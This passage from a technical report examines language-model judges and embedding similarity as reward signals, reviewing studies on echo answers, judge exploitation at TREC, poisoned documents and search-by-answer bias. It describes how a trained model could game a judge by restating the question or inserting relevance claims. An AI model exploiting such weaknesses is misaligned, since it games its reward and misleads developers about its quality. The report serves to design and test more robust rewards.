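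Saha and colleagues also asked models to highlight the relevant text, to check whether they based correct judgments on the right passages. In relevant articles, people had also highlighted 53 to 62% of the text that GPT-4.1-mini highlighted, and the model found 67 to 84% of the text that people had highlighted. Both figures varied with the examples in the prompt and the year of the collection. With one set of examples, Llama highlighted more than half of the article in 70 to 81% of cases. Both models were less precise when the relevant text was in several places.

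These results don't establish why a model accepted an article, because the labels and the highlights came from separate prompts. We also know little about how well two people would agree on what to highlight. The results do suggest that a judge may have trouble with long answers, where the sentence that answers the question is a small part of the text.

### Texts that repeat the question

The echo from the start of the report had the highest embedding similarity of the three answers. A judge that reads the answer should reject it, but some judges can be fooled in a similar way. In 2024 Marwah Alaofi and colleagues compared labels from many models with human labels. Arabzadeh and Clarke report that Alaofi's team could make a model label a passage relevant by adding the query's words to it, or by adding a statement that it was relevant. The ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making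 and Society, where Alaofi did this research, concludes that "non-relevant" labels from models are generally reliable but "relevant" labels are less so.

Yu and colleagues separated the effect of words from the effect of meaning. They took passages that both people and the model had called irrelevant and added one sentence at the start. For the query "do goldfish grow", they used three versions:

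- an answer that avoided both "goldfish" and "grow"
- a sentence that mentioned both words only as an example of word grouping
- the query itself

Only the first version adds anything relevant. Most of the models gave it a 1 or a 2. Yu and colleagues consider these grades too low, though a 2 seems right on the TREC scale for an answer surrounded by other text. The second version raised Gemma's grades about as much as the real answer did, while Qwen still mostly gave 0s. When the query was added, Gemma gave most of the irrelevant passages a 3, but Qwen's and Mistral's grades were largely unaffected. The weakness therefore varies widely between models, even among small ones.

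Saha and colleagues found less evidence of it. For irrelevant articles near the top of the search results, the correlation between Llama's relevance estimates and BM25, a standard score for matching words, was only 0.26 to 0.28.

The two results are compatible. Articles near the top of search results mostly share words with the query, so word overlap varies less among them and a correlation is harder to detect. Yu and colleagues instead changed the words and measured the effect. Their experiment is closer to training, where a model can add the question's words to any answer if that raises the reward.

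Length also affects the grade. When Yu and colleagues had another model shorten passages without changing their meaning, judges graded the shorter versions lower. Lengthening passages raised grades that had been low, but sometimes lowered the grades of highly relevant passages. Such a judge could grade the plain answer about rice below a longer version of the same answer.

### Systems that contain the judge

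Soboroff's objection to using language models as judges would apply even if they were much better at it. He argues that finding relevant texts and judging relevance are the same task, since both mean predicting whether a text is relevant. If a model were the best available judge, developers would use it as their search system, and it would then get a perfect score because it would be judging its own results.

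A better system would score lower. Suppose a judge gives the correct yes-or-no label for 80% of texts, and a new system is correct for 95%. If their errors are independent, the system agrees with the judge when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.95 \times 0.80 + 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.77$$

So the better system scores 77%, while a copy of the judge scores 100%. The same ceiling applies to human labels, as Soboroff acknowledges, but developers can't build a human assessor into a search system the way they can a language model.

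Clarke and Dietz tried to exploit UMBRELA, a language model judge, at TREC 2024. Clarke's team collected the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary runs, then had GPT-4o grade them and compare the top-graded passages in pairs. The resulting run ranked 5th when scored with UMBRELA's labels and 28th with human labels. The team had not used UMBRELA's prompt, so an entrant could exploit the judge without knowing exactly how it worked.

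They then simulated what would happen if everybody did something similar. They reordered every run by UMBRELA's grades and evaluated the new runs with both sets of labels. Human labels showed that reordering consistently improved the runs. But the judge had become much worse at telling which run was best:

| Runs compared | Tau before reordering | Tau after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Best 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
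| Best 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Best 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Twelve runs now had an nDCG above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels. With human labels, the same runs scored between 0.68 and 0.72.

The inflated scores are the strongest part of this evidence. The effect on the ranking is less clear, since agreement about the best 20 runs was already poor and fell only a little further. Among the best five runs, tau was -0.40, but five runs make only ten pairs. The judge and the human assessors agreed on the order of three pairs and disagreed on seven.

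### Deciding who is wrong

Thomas and colleagues (2026) reply that critics have mostly shown that language-model judges differ from human assessors, not that the models are wrong. Most human assessors, like the models, are third parties who don't need the information themselves, and crowd workers have biases and take shortcuts. The fair test is whether the models or the human assessors come closer to real searchers' judgments.

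They think banning model judges wouldn't solve the circularity problem either. If one medical professional helps to rank documents and another with similar qualifications assesses them, the system and the evaluation also share a way of thinking, and it isn't obvious where to draw the line. They recommend improving the evaluation when systems come close to a perfect score on it. They accept that model judges have weak spots. In their experience, models detect spam well but seem poor at evaluating medical text.

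The podcast study supports the reply. Mansour and colleagues had five models relabel 18,284 pairs of requests and transcripts of two-minute podcast segments from TREC. Tau between the rankings based on model labels and those based on human labels was 0.79 to 0.85 for the 2020 data but fell to between 0.41 and 0.62 for 2021, which looks like a failure of the judges.

They then sampled 22 of the 826 pairs on which the TREC assessor and the majority of the models were furthest apart, and three search researchers judged them again. The researchers agreed well with the models (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71 to 0.86), but agreed with the TREC assessors far less than expected by chance (alpha of -0.77 to -0.55).

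The sample exaggerates the contrast because the two sides had graded these pairs at opposite ends of the scale, so anyone who agreed with one side had to disagree with the other. The sample is also small, at 22 pairs, and the three researchers were third parties. Even so, the result shows that human labels can be the ones at fault, and that a low tau alone doesn't show that a model is a poor judge. But the models' labels also seemed to favour systems that match words. With one model's labels, the BM25 system rose from 18th place to 9th in the 2021 ranking.

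### Judging whole answers

All of these studies used texts retrieved by a search system, whereas a reward applies to answers that a model has written. Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Auto-Judge*. They collected generated answers with citations from three TREC 2025 tracks and checked how well simple judges could reproduce the official rankings of the systems that wrote them.

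In the RAG track, assessors scored an answer by the essential facts it contained. In RAGTIME, the official scores covered the facts in a report and the support from its citations. In DRAGUN, a report had to help readers decide whether to trust a news article. Farzi and colleagues used UMBRELA's prompt for RAG and RAGTIME and wrote a new one for DRAGUN. Their baseline, which used no language model, combined BM25, matches with the question's words and a penalty for very short or very long answers.

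| Kendall's tau with the official ranking | RAG | RAGTIME, facts covered | DRAGUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching and length | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

UMBRELA's tau was 0.89 for retrieved passages but about 0.5 for RAG answers. The comparison isn't exact, because the models, systems and official measure all differed. But the gap is large, and one cause may be that a single grade from 0 to 3 is too coarse to show which of two competent answers contains more of the essential facts.

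In DRAGUN, counting words reproduced the official ranking of systems better than either model did, although the models ordered the top systems better, as measured by a version of tau that gives those systems more weight. A prompt about relevance, or even credibility, may not measure what the assessors of a particular task had in mind, so a judge that works in one track has to be checked again in the next.

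The high figures for RAGTIME also call for caution, because they measure agreement with another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, which produced the track's official scores. Llama 3.1 did better than Qwen in this track and worse in the other two, as one would expect if related models judge similarly.

Farzi and colleagues also tested a citation check, in which Llama decided whether each cited document supported the sentence that cited it. They combined the share of supported sentences, *s*, with UMBRELA's grade divided by 3, *u*, using the harmonic mean:

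$$F_1 = \frac{2su}{s + u}$$

An answer with the top grade gets 0.67 if half of its sentences are supported and 0 if none are. A plain average would give the unsupported answer 0.5, letting its relevance partly make up for the missing support. The citation check raised Qwen's tau against RAGTIME's official combined score from 0.47 to 0.58 but barely changed Llama's, which went from 0.54 to 0.53.

The gain for Qwen suggests that some of the shortfall came from using a relevance judge to predict a broader score. This is another reason to keep the scores in a reward separate and to check each one against labels for only the quality it is meant to measure.

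### The judge as a source of reward

The circularity argument needs adjusting for training, because a developer who trains on a judge's grades wants the model to learn from them, whereas a search team that copies the judge is gaming a competition. Clarke and Dietz's simulation is mildly encouraging for training. They reordered passages by a judge's grades, which closely resembles best-of-N selection, and the results improved according to human labels.

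The same simulation shows that the reward can't measure whether training worked. A developer who saw scores of 0.95 couldn't tell that people would give the same answers 0.70. Someone other than the judge has to evaluate the trained model, preferably the people who asked the questions.

Optimizing harder for the judge's scores may also bring smaller benefits. Clarke's team entered a second run that only reordered a standard list by a model's grades. With human labels, it rose from 9th place to 4th. The more elaborate run, built to score well with the judge, came 28th. This is weak evidence because the two runs differed in other ways, but it fits the general worry about proxies.

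Thomas and colleagues' reply is less reassuring for a reward than for an evaluation. A model may well be as accurate as a crowd worker, but a single model repeats its mistakes on every question and at every training step, while the mistakes of different crowd workers partly cancel out. Using several models only partly solves this, because models often agree more with each other than with people, according to research reviewed in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026).

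Rare mistakes matter too. Suppose a model can't answer a question and writes 100 off-topic replies, and the judge wrongly gives the top grade to 1% of such replies. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one reply gets the top grade is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} = 0.63$$

Best-of-N selection would then choose that reply, and reinforcement learning would make replies like it more likely. In an evaluation, the same 1% error rate would hardly matter.

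In one situation Soboroff describes, a model can serve as assessor because it has information that the systems under evaluation lack, such as human labels for the same requests. A developer can give the judge a similar advantage. For questions taken from real conversations, the judge could see what the user wrote next, such as "I meant rice I've already frozen", while the model in training sees only the question.

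Human labels for every question would be better, but a narrative for each common type of question would cost much less.

Whether a model compares passages or grades them separately also affects the results. Arabzadeh and Clarke paired passages that had the highest human grade for a request with irrelevant ones. GPT-4o chose the better passage in 91% of pairs when it saw both, while UMBRELA, which grades each passage separately, ordered 79% of them correctly. However, UMBRELA's ranking of search systems was closer to the human ranking. The best method for evaluating search systems may therefore not be the best for a reward, which has to order answers to the same question.

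Comparing eight answers in pairs takes 28 calls to the judge, or 56 if it sees each pair in both orders, whereas grading them separately takes eight. Small judges are also unreliable at comparing passages. Yu and colleagues' four models reversed their choice in 24 to 45% of pairs when the passages swapped places, though they were right in 85 to 93% of the remaining pairs.

A cheaper option is to use the judge only to check whether an answer meets the minimum level of relevance suggested in the previous section, since judges agree more closely with people on two grades than on four. The developer would first have to measure both false acceptances and false rejections, because a judge like Llama 3.1 8B would accept most irrelevant answers and one like GPT-4o-mini would reject many relevant ones.

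Most of the judges in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so a current model may make far fewer mistakes. The developer can test this with the degraded pairs described earlier, especially the pair in which the worse reply repeats the question. If the judge accepts "Many people wonder how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge" as an answer, the developer needs a different judge or prompt before training starts.

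## What embedding similarity measures and what it misses

Comparing embeddings takes far less compute than running a language-model judge, but it uses less information. A judge processes the question and answer together, while an embedding model turns each into a vector separately, and cosine similarity depends only on those two vectors. Whether cosine similarity can identify an on-topic answer therefore depends on what the model learned to encode in the vectors during training.

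### A case in two dimensions

Suppose an embedding has only two entries. The first measures how much a text is about storing cooked rice. The second is positive if the text gives a storage time of three days, negative if it gives ten days, and zero if it gives no time. Every vector has length 1, so the cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

| Text | Vector | Cosine with the question |
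|---|---|---|
| Question | (1, 0) | |
| Restated question | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Correct answer, "three days" | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 |
| Wrong answer, "ten days" | (0.8, -0.6) | 0.8 |

For the correct answer, the sum is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. Stating a storage time lowers the score, because a vector of length 1 can only have a larger second entry if its first entry is smaller. The larger second entry adds nothing to the sum, since the question's second entry is 0.

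Both answers pass the narrow test, so the tie is correct. The mistake is in the first row of scores, where the restatement gets the maximum despite failing the test.

Real embeddings follow the same arithmetic. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) used a statistical method to find interpretable axes, and they read the cosine as the sum of the meaning that two texts share on each axis. Content that appears in only one of the texts adds nothing to this sum. An answer that restates the question also keeps its advantage. If a model uses the same encoder (the network that turns a text into a vector) for questions and answers, an exact copy of the question has a cosine of 1 with it, and training cannot give any answer a higher score.

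The two-dimensional case leaves out what a model can learn from pairs of questions and answers. Some search models have one encoder for questions and another for passages, so the same words can have different vectors as a question and as an answer. Suppose each vector now has three entries: the subject, whether the text asks for or states a storage time, and which time it states.

| Text | Vector | Cosine with the question |
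|---|---|---|
| Question, from the question encoder | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | |
| Restated question, from the passage encoder | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| "Three days" | (0.67, 0.67, 0.33) | 0.93 |
| "Ten days" | (0.67, 0.67, -0.33) | 0.93 |

These scores agree with the narrow test. Developers train on question-answer pairs hoping to get vectors like these, but this training could instead move the question's vector towards one particular answer. If the question's vector in the two-dimensional case moved to (0.8, 0.6), the correct answer would score 1 and the wrong one 0.28, and the score would no longer measure relevance alone.

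### When rescaling changes the cosine

In some models the cosine isn't even well defined. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear models that recommend items, such as films, to users. The data form a table *X* with a row for each user and a column for each film. The model approximates it by *XAB*ᵀ, where the rows of *XA* are the users' embeddings and the rows of *B* are the films' embeddings. Its prediction for a user and a film is their dot product, which is the top of the cosine fraction without the division by lengths. One common training objective is

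$$\min_{A,B}\; \lVert X - XAB^\top \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert AB^\top \rVert^2$$

The first term penalizes wrong predictions and the second penalizes large values in *AB*ᵀ. The matrices *A* and *B* appear only as this product. Now take any diagonal matrix *D* with positive entries, which stretches or shrinks each axis by its own factor:

$$(AD)(BD^{-1})^\top = A D D^{-1} B^\top = AB^\top$$

Stretching the users' embeddings and shrinking the films' embeddings to match leaves every prediction unchanged, so training has no reason to favour one *D* over another. But the cosine between films *i* and *j* becomes

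$$\frac{b_i D^{-2} b_j^\top}{\lVert b_i D^{-1} \rVert \, \lVert b_j D^{-1} \rVert}$$

and this does depend on *D*. A small example shows how much it can change:

| User | Film 1 | Film 2 | Predictions | Cosine of the two films | Cosine of user and film 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, -1) | 4 and 2 | 0 | 0.89 |
| (1.5, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, -1) | 4 and 2 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| (3, 0.5) | (1, 2) | (1, -2) | 4 and 2 | -0.6 | 0.59 |

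The models in all three rows make the same predictions. Steck and colleagues found that when embeddings have as many entries as there are films, one choice of *D* makes the cosine between any two different films exactly zero.

The problem depends on the training objective. If the penalty applies to the users' and films' embeddings separately, the solution can vary only by rotating all the vectors together, which doesn't change the angles between them. The cosines are then unique, though Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of similarity. The researchers also tested both objectives on simulated data with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, and the item cosines looked very different across rescalings.

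Steck and colleagues expected deep networks to have similar or larger problems but didn't test any. Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the freedom to rescale the vectors disappears when the training loss uses vectors of length 1, as contrastive losses for text embeddings commonly do, because rescaling would change their lengths. His proof has a gap, because rescaling could move the two films in the table from a cosine of 0 to 0.6 while keeping both at length 1. But adding a third film at (1, 0) rules this out, and a large and varied collection of texts almost certainly would too. Steck and colleagues themselves suggest training on the cosine as a remedy.

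So the argument is no reason to distrust a text embedding model trained on cosines. It does apply to a model with separate encoders trained on dot products, if a developer then scores answers with cosines. Bouhsine accepts this, and adds that rescaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help. The developer should score answers with the same formula used in training. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) also gives a simple way to check whether the cosine is reliable for a given encoder.

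Even a well-defined cosine can measure the wrong thing. In the two-dimensional rice case, the cosines are not arbitrary, but the restatement still scores highest.

### Controlled tests of search models

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested which features of a text raise its score from dense retrievers, which are search models that rank texts by comparing embeddings. The researchers started from Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked facts, such as where Albert Einstein was educated. They turned each fact into a question and kept only the questions that a single sentence in the article answered. For each test, they used 250 questions and compared the scores of paired documents that differed in one respect.

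In four of the tests, both documents contain the answer:

| Feature | Document with the higher average score | Document with the lower average score |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The answering sentence alone | The same sentence followed by the rest of the article |
| Position | The answering sentence at the start | The same sentence at the end |
| Literal matching | The name as the question gives it, "Seyhun" | Another form of the name, "Houshang Seyhoun" |
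| Repeated names | The answering sentence and two more that name the subject | The answering sentence and two that don't |

Fayyaz and colleagues report the size of each effect as a t-statistic, the average difference in score divided by its standard error. For literal matching, the t-statistic was 14.4 for a version of the retriever Contriever and 16.6 for another retriever, Dragon+. With 250 pairs, a t-statistic of 16 means that the average difference is about as large as the standard deviation of the differences, so the effect was quite consistent. The scores were dot products, so differences in vector length may have contributed to the effect.

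Not all of these preferences are faults. TREC's scale also gives a lower grade to an answer buried in other material. Fayyaz and colleagues attribute the length effect to dilution, in which unrelated sentences pull the single vector for the whole text away from the answer. A reward based on embedding similarity would at least discourage padding, whereas Yu and colleagues found that language-model judges often gave shortened passages lower grades than the originals. The test of repeated names doesn't fully isolate repetition, because sentences that name the subject are also more on topic. The literal-matching result is harder to excuse, since both documents are about the same man and give the same date of birth.

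A fifth test compared two documents, one that opened with a sentence answering the question and one that opened with a sentence naming the subject but not answering the question. The Dragon models most clearly scored the answering document higher. The basic version of Contriever, trained without relevance labels, tended to score it lower. Its training pairs came from segments of the same document, so they did not teach it to distinguish an answer from other text on the subject. This supports the idea that training on questions and labelled passages reduces the problem in the two-dimensional case.

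That training helped very little once several biases were combined. For each question, Fayyaz and colleagues wrote a "foil" containing the subject's name twice and a sentence about the subject that didn't answer the question. The competing document had the answering sentence between two copies of the same four unrelated sentences. For a question about who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the foil repeated the title and mentioned mixed reviews. The other document named Ubisoft, surrounded by sentences about a town in Nigeria.

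The six main retrievers scored the answering document higher in 0.4 to 2.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. ColBERTv2, which keeps a separate vector for each token, did so in 7.6% of pairs, and ReasonIR-8B, the best of the eight, did so in 8.0%.

The test is extreme, because few documents have eight of nine sentences about something else. It also combines the biases with heavy dilution, so it can't show how often a short echo would beat a short, plain answer. Still, the foil looks a lot like the echo about rice, and a TREC assessor would give it at most a 1 out of 3.

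### Changing the question instead

Rewording the question might reduce these biases without changing the embedding model. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the same benchmark with six retrievers. With the original questions, the bias was statistically significant in 21 of the 24 combinations of retriever and bias. When a language model reworded the questions, the average t-statistic fell from 8.72 to 4.02.

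Much of that improvement is misleading, because a t-statistic also falls when scores become noisier. Goyal and colleagues checked how strongly the scores correlated with each feature and found that the correlation with repeated question words more than doubled after rewording. On the foil test, rewording raised one retriever, COCO-DR, from 2.0% to 3.6% and didn't help the other two they report.

Another method, HyDE, uses a language model to write an imaginary passage that answers the question, then compares documents with that passage. In the two-dimensional case, this would replace (1, 0) with something like (0.8, 0.6), and the restatement would lose its advantage. HyDE raised COCO-DR's accuracy on the foil test to 20%. Accuracy reached 26% when the language model was first trained on the source article, but that article contains the answer, so the extra gain may not carry over to new questions.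 The other two retrievers never got above about 5% with any method.

### The effect on generated answers

Fayyaz and colleagues also measured how accurately language models answer from the documents that these retrievers favour. When given the document containing the answer, GPT-4o was right 93.6% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 88.0%. When given the foil, both did slightly worse than with no document, partly because they sometimes declined to answer.

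The researchers then added a false answer to each foil, for instance that Electronic Arts had published the game. The six retrievers scored this poisoned document above the correct one in 98.8 to 100% of pairs. When the language models were given the poisoned document, their performance was 34% lower than with no document at all. The researchers gave the models the documents directly, so the experiment measures how much a poisoned document lowers performance once a model receives it, but not how often a real search would return one.

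The poisoned document passes the narrow test, so even a perfect relevance score would not protect against it. The foil without the false answer is better evidence that embedding similarity can fail to measure relevance.

### Scores that favour an expected answer

Training on question-answer pairs can also teach an embedding model to favor one particular answer. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) call this search-by-answer bias in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*. They first compared the probabilities each model gave to a question's recorded answer and an alternative. For example, they compared "India", the recorded answer, with "Bulgaria" in the sentence "Mukul Roy is a citizen of ___". They kept 1,000 examples per model in which the recorded answer was more probable, then ran two tests.

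The first comparison was between "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" and "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria". Both would answer the question if true, so a pure relevance score should favour each about half the time. The second was between the Bulgaria sentence and "Mukul Roy died in India", which contains the expected answer but isn't about citizenship, so a pure relevance score should never favour it.

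| Model | Favoured the expected answer, both sentences relevant | Favoured the expected answer in the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal relevance score | 50% | 0% |
| DPR | 62.5% | 36.6% |
| Contriever | 72.3% | 38.2% |
| E5-large | 91.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 90.9% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 94.6% | 65.0% |

The scores tended to favour the expected answer more when it was more probable relative to the alternative. Correlations across all eight models ranged from 0.21 to 0.52 in the first test and from 0.13 to 0.30 in the second.

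These percentages would be lower for a random set of questions, because the examples include only questions where the model already leaned towards the recorded answer. Results on the second test also vary widely with the kind of fact. Qwen3-Embedding-8B favoured the irrelevant sentence in 97.7% of questions about which country something belongs to, but never in questions about diplomatic relations. Some of the "irrelevant" sentences about countries give the location of an organization's headquarters, which is reasonable evidence of its country. The first test doesn't have this problem, and its results are more striking.

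The sentences came from templates, so Avigad and colleagues also searched a natural collection for questions with several correct answers. For every retriever they tested, a passage with one correct answer tended to rank above passages with the others if the retriever's model already gave that answer a high probability.

For the rice question, an embedding model with this bias would score "three days" higher than "ten days". This mixes truth into a score that is supposed to measure relevance, and the accuracy of that truth signal depends on the facts stored in the model. If food-safety advice changed to two days, "three days" would still score higher. The developer's test pair of "three days" and "ten days" would reveal the bias.

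### Text written by language models

Dai and colleagues had found that neural search models rank text by language models above human text with the same content. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, investigated where this preference comes from. They used two collections that paired every human passage with a rewrite by the language model Llama 2, meant to keep its meaning. They ran searches over both versions together and calculated nDCG separately for each. nDCG for the first result is essentially the share of questions for which that version of a relevant passage came top.

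Contriever shows the effect of training most clearly:

| Contriever's training | Collection | Human version | Llama version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without labels | SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Then on MS MARCO | SciFact | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Without labels | NQ320K (Google questions) | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Then on MS MARCO | NQ320K | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Then on NQ320K's human passages | NQ320K | 0.42 | 0.15 |
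| Then on NQ320K's Llama passages | NQ320K | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Each "then" marks further training that starts from the version without labels. Training on MS MARCO, which many developers use, reversed Contriever's preference in both collections. Across four models and two collections, this training led to a preference for the Llama version in seven of eight cases. Models without it differed in which version they favored, so the preference isn't inherent in dense retrieval.

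One earlier explanation of why retrievers prefer text written by language models was that it is more predictable, and retrievers score predictable text higher. Xion and Nejdl tested this using the retrievers' own encoders. The more predictable version of a passage got the higher relevance score about half the time or less, with a low of 42% for basic Contriever on SciFact. Predictability therefore doesn't explain the preference, and Xion and Nejdl don't know the cause.

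If style alone can decide whether a machine-written or human-written version of a text ranks first when both have the same meaning, it can also influence which of two equally relevant answers gets the higher reward. A preference for machine-written text doesn't directly favour one answer over another during training, because a language model writes all of them, but the answers can still differ in style.

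### Embeddings as search tools

Embeddings are still very good at search. Fayyaz and colleagues measured how well the same retrievers found passages for Google questions in a collection of 2,681,468 passages. The best, Dragon RoBERTa, placed on average three quarters of the relevant passages in its first ten results (a recall of 0.75), which it couldn't have done without distinguishing one subject from another. Its nDCG over the first ten was 0.55, which shows that the right passage often wasn't first and that these models find the right subject more easily than they choose the best passage on it.

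Training with labels matters here as well. Basic Contriever's recall was 0.41, and training on MS MARCO raised it to 0.71.

Embeddings also compare well with language models on ranking. Benescu and de Jong (2026), in *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, ranked the judged passages from TREC's 2019 deep learning collection with two embedding models, one from Google and one with open weights, and with language models that included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best language models only matched the embeddings on nDCG. Google's embeddings cost $0.15 per million tokens, while GPT-5.1 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

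The comparison put the judges at a slight disadvantage, because they could give only four grades, which leaves many ties in a ranking, and GPT-5.1 ran without reasoning. It is still good evidence that a developer doesn't need a large language model to put ordinary passages in roughly the right order. Embedding similarity is also consistent from one run to the next.

With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.1 gave the top grade to 94 passages that the human assessors had called irrelevant. Benescu and de Jong reviewed these passages themselves and decided that the assessors were wrong about 89 of them. Some of their decisions are generous. For the request "example of monotonic function", they accepted a passage about a percentage that had grown at successive elections.

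The embedding similarities of individual passages are more informative:

| Request | Passage | Answers the request, according to Benescu and de Jong | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| do goldfish grow | Gives typical lengths without naming goldfish | Yes | 0.35 |
| is cdg airport in main paris | Places it 25 km north-east of Paris | Yes | 0.47 |
| is cdg airport in main paris | Lists things that "CDG" may refer to | No | 0.52 |
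| exons definition biology | Defines an exon as a portion of DNA | Yes | 0.55 |
| exons definition biology | Describes how cells process RNA and keep the exons | No | 0.67 |
| lps laws definition | Describes lipopolysaccharides, a type of molecule | No | 0.69 |

In both the airport and exon examples, the passage that doesn't answer the question scores higher than the one that does. These are only two pairs, chosen from cases where a judge and an assessor disagreed, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens. But they show that the two-dimensional problem also occurs in real embeddings, with ordinary text that nobody wrote to fool a scorer.

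### Distinctions the score can carry

Embedding similarity can reliably separate an answer about rice from a page about tomatoes. If the model was trained on questions with labelled passages, the score can also carry some information about whether a text answers the question. But a repeated name or a change of wording can outweigh that information, so the score shouldn't be used to choose between two answers on the same subject.

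Embedding similarity has the most trouble distinguishing an answer from a restatement of the question. With a shared encoder, an answer can never score higher than an exact copy of the question. With separate encoders it might, so the developer has to test the particular model. Where the score separates true answers from false ones, the difference reflects what the embedding model learned in training.

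This limits the use of similarity as a minimum requirement. In Benescu and de Jong's data, passages that GPT-5.1 and the assessors both considered relevant had an average similarity of only 0.50. A minimum of 0.70, which looked sensible for the invented rice scores, would have rejected every passage in the table above. The developer therefore has to set the minimum from labelled examples, separately for each embedding model. A minimum low enough to accept the goldfish answer at 0.35 will also accept the list of things called CDG and the description of lipopolysaccharides.

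## Rewarding similarity to a reference answer

Comparing an answer with its question favours answers that restate the question, because the question doesn't contain the answer. A developer who has a trusted answer, called a reference, can compare the model's answer with that instead. Tutors, translators or stronger models can write the references. In *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025), for example, a "parent" model writes a reference for each prompt, and a weaker "child" model gets a higher reward the closer its output is to that reference.

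### Three formulas

The simplest version embeds both texts and takes the cosine. If *f* is the embedding model, *y* the model's answer and *y*\* the reference, the score is

$$s(y, y^*) = \cos\big(f(y), f(y^*)\big)$$

BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) introduced, compares the texts token by token. It pairs each token with the one in the other text whose vector is most similar. Recall averages these cosines over the tokens of the reference, precision averages them over the tokens of the answer, and F1 combines the two:

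$$R = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\cos(y^*_i, y_j) \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\cos(y^*_i, y_j) \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A missing fact tends to lower recall, and padding tends to lower precision. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) uses this F1 score as the reward for open-ended answers.

BERTScore was designed to recognize paraphrases. With the reference "people like foreign cars", older word-matching metrics scored "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". In tests on translation systems, BERTScore's average F1 correlated at 0.98 or higher with human ratings for six of the seven languages translated into English. For Turkish, which had only five systems, the correlation was 0.50. These correlations use averages over many sentences, so, like stable system rankings, they are weak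 evidence about single answers.

The third formula comes from work on Tibetan, a language with little training data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, set a threshold τ on the cosine and stretch whatever lies above it:

$$R_{\text{sim}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \le \tau \\[4pt] \dfrac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau} & \text{if } s > \tau \end{cases}$$

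They set τ at the level the model had reached before reinforcement learning, so that it earns nothing for output no better than that.

### Three answers and one negation

Suppose the reference is "Rice keeps three days", and treat each word as one token. The cosines below are invented, and τ is 0.60.

| Answer | Sentence cosine | After threshold and rescaling | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rice never keeps three days" | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
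| "It lasts 72 hours" | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| "Rice needs boiling water" | 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 |

The first answer contradicts the reference and gets the highest score in every column. For BERTScore, suppose the four words it shares with the reference each match at 0.95 and "never" matches nothing better than 0.50. Recall is then 0.95, because every word of the reference has a close match. Precision is (4 × 0.95 + 0.50)/5 = 0.86, so F1 is 0.90. The correct paraphrase scores lower because it loses a little on every word, and these losses add up to more than the contradiction loses on "never".

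A wrong name also lowers the similarity score too little. BERTScore has an option that gives rare words more weight, which would make a wrong name lower the score more. But "not" and "never" are common words, so the same option could make a negation lower the score even less.

Rescaling doesn't correct the order of the answers, and in GRPO it may have no effect. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GRPO that subtracts the average reward of the sampled answers from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The three answers end up at 0.95, 0.44 and -1.38 with either the raw or the rescaled cosines, because stretching all the rewards by the same factor cancels out.

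The threshold has an effect only when some answers fall below it. If the boiling-water answer had a cosine of 0.40, the top two answers would be 0.30 apart after GRPO's adjustment with raw cosines, and 0.51 apart with the threshold. The wider gap helps if the similarity score orders the best answers correctly, but here it strengthens the preference for the contradiction. Rescaling also matters when the developer adds other rewards, because it changes the weight of similarity relative to them.

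### Where similarity rewards have helped

Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model for the Italian medical-school entrance exam, which is multiple choice. The model had to explain its choices, and tutors had written the reference explanations. After training on textbooks and worked examples, the model went through 1,000 steps of GRPO with six answers per question. The reward for an explanation was

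$$4\,\big[\cos(v_{\text{answer}}, v_{\text{reference}}) - \cos(v_{\text{answer}}, v_{\text{average}})\big]$$

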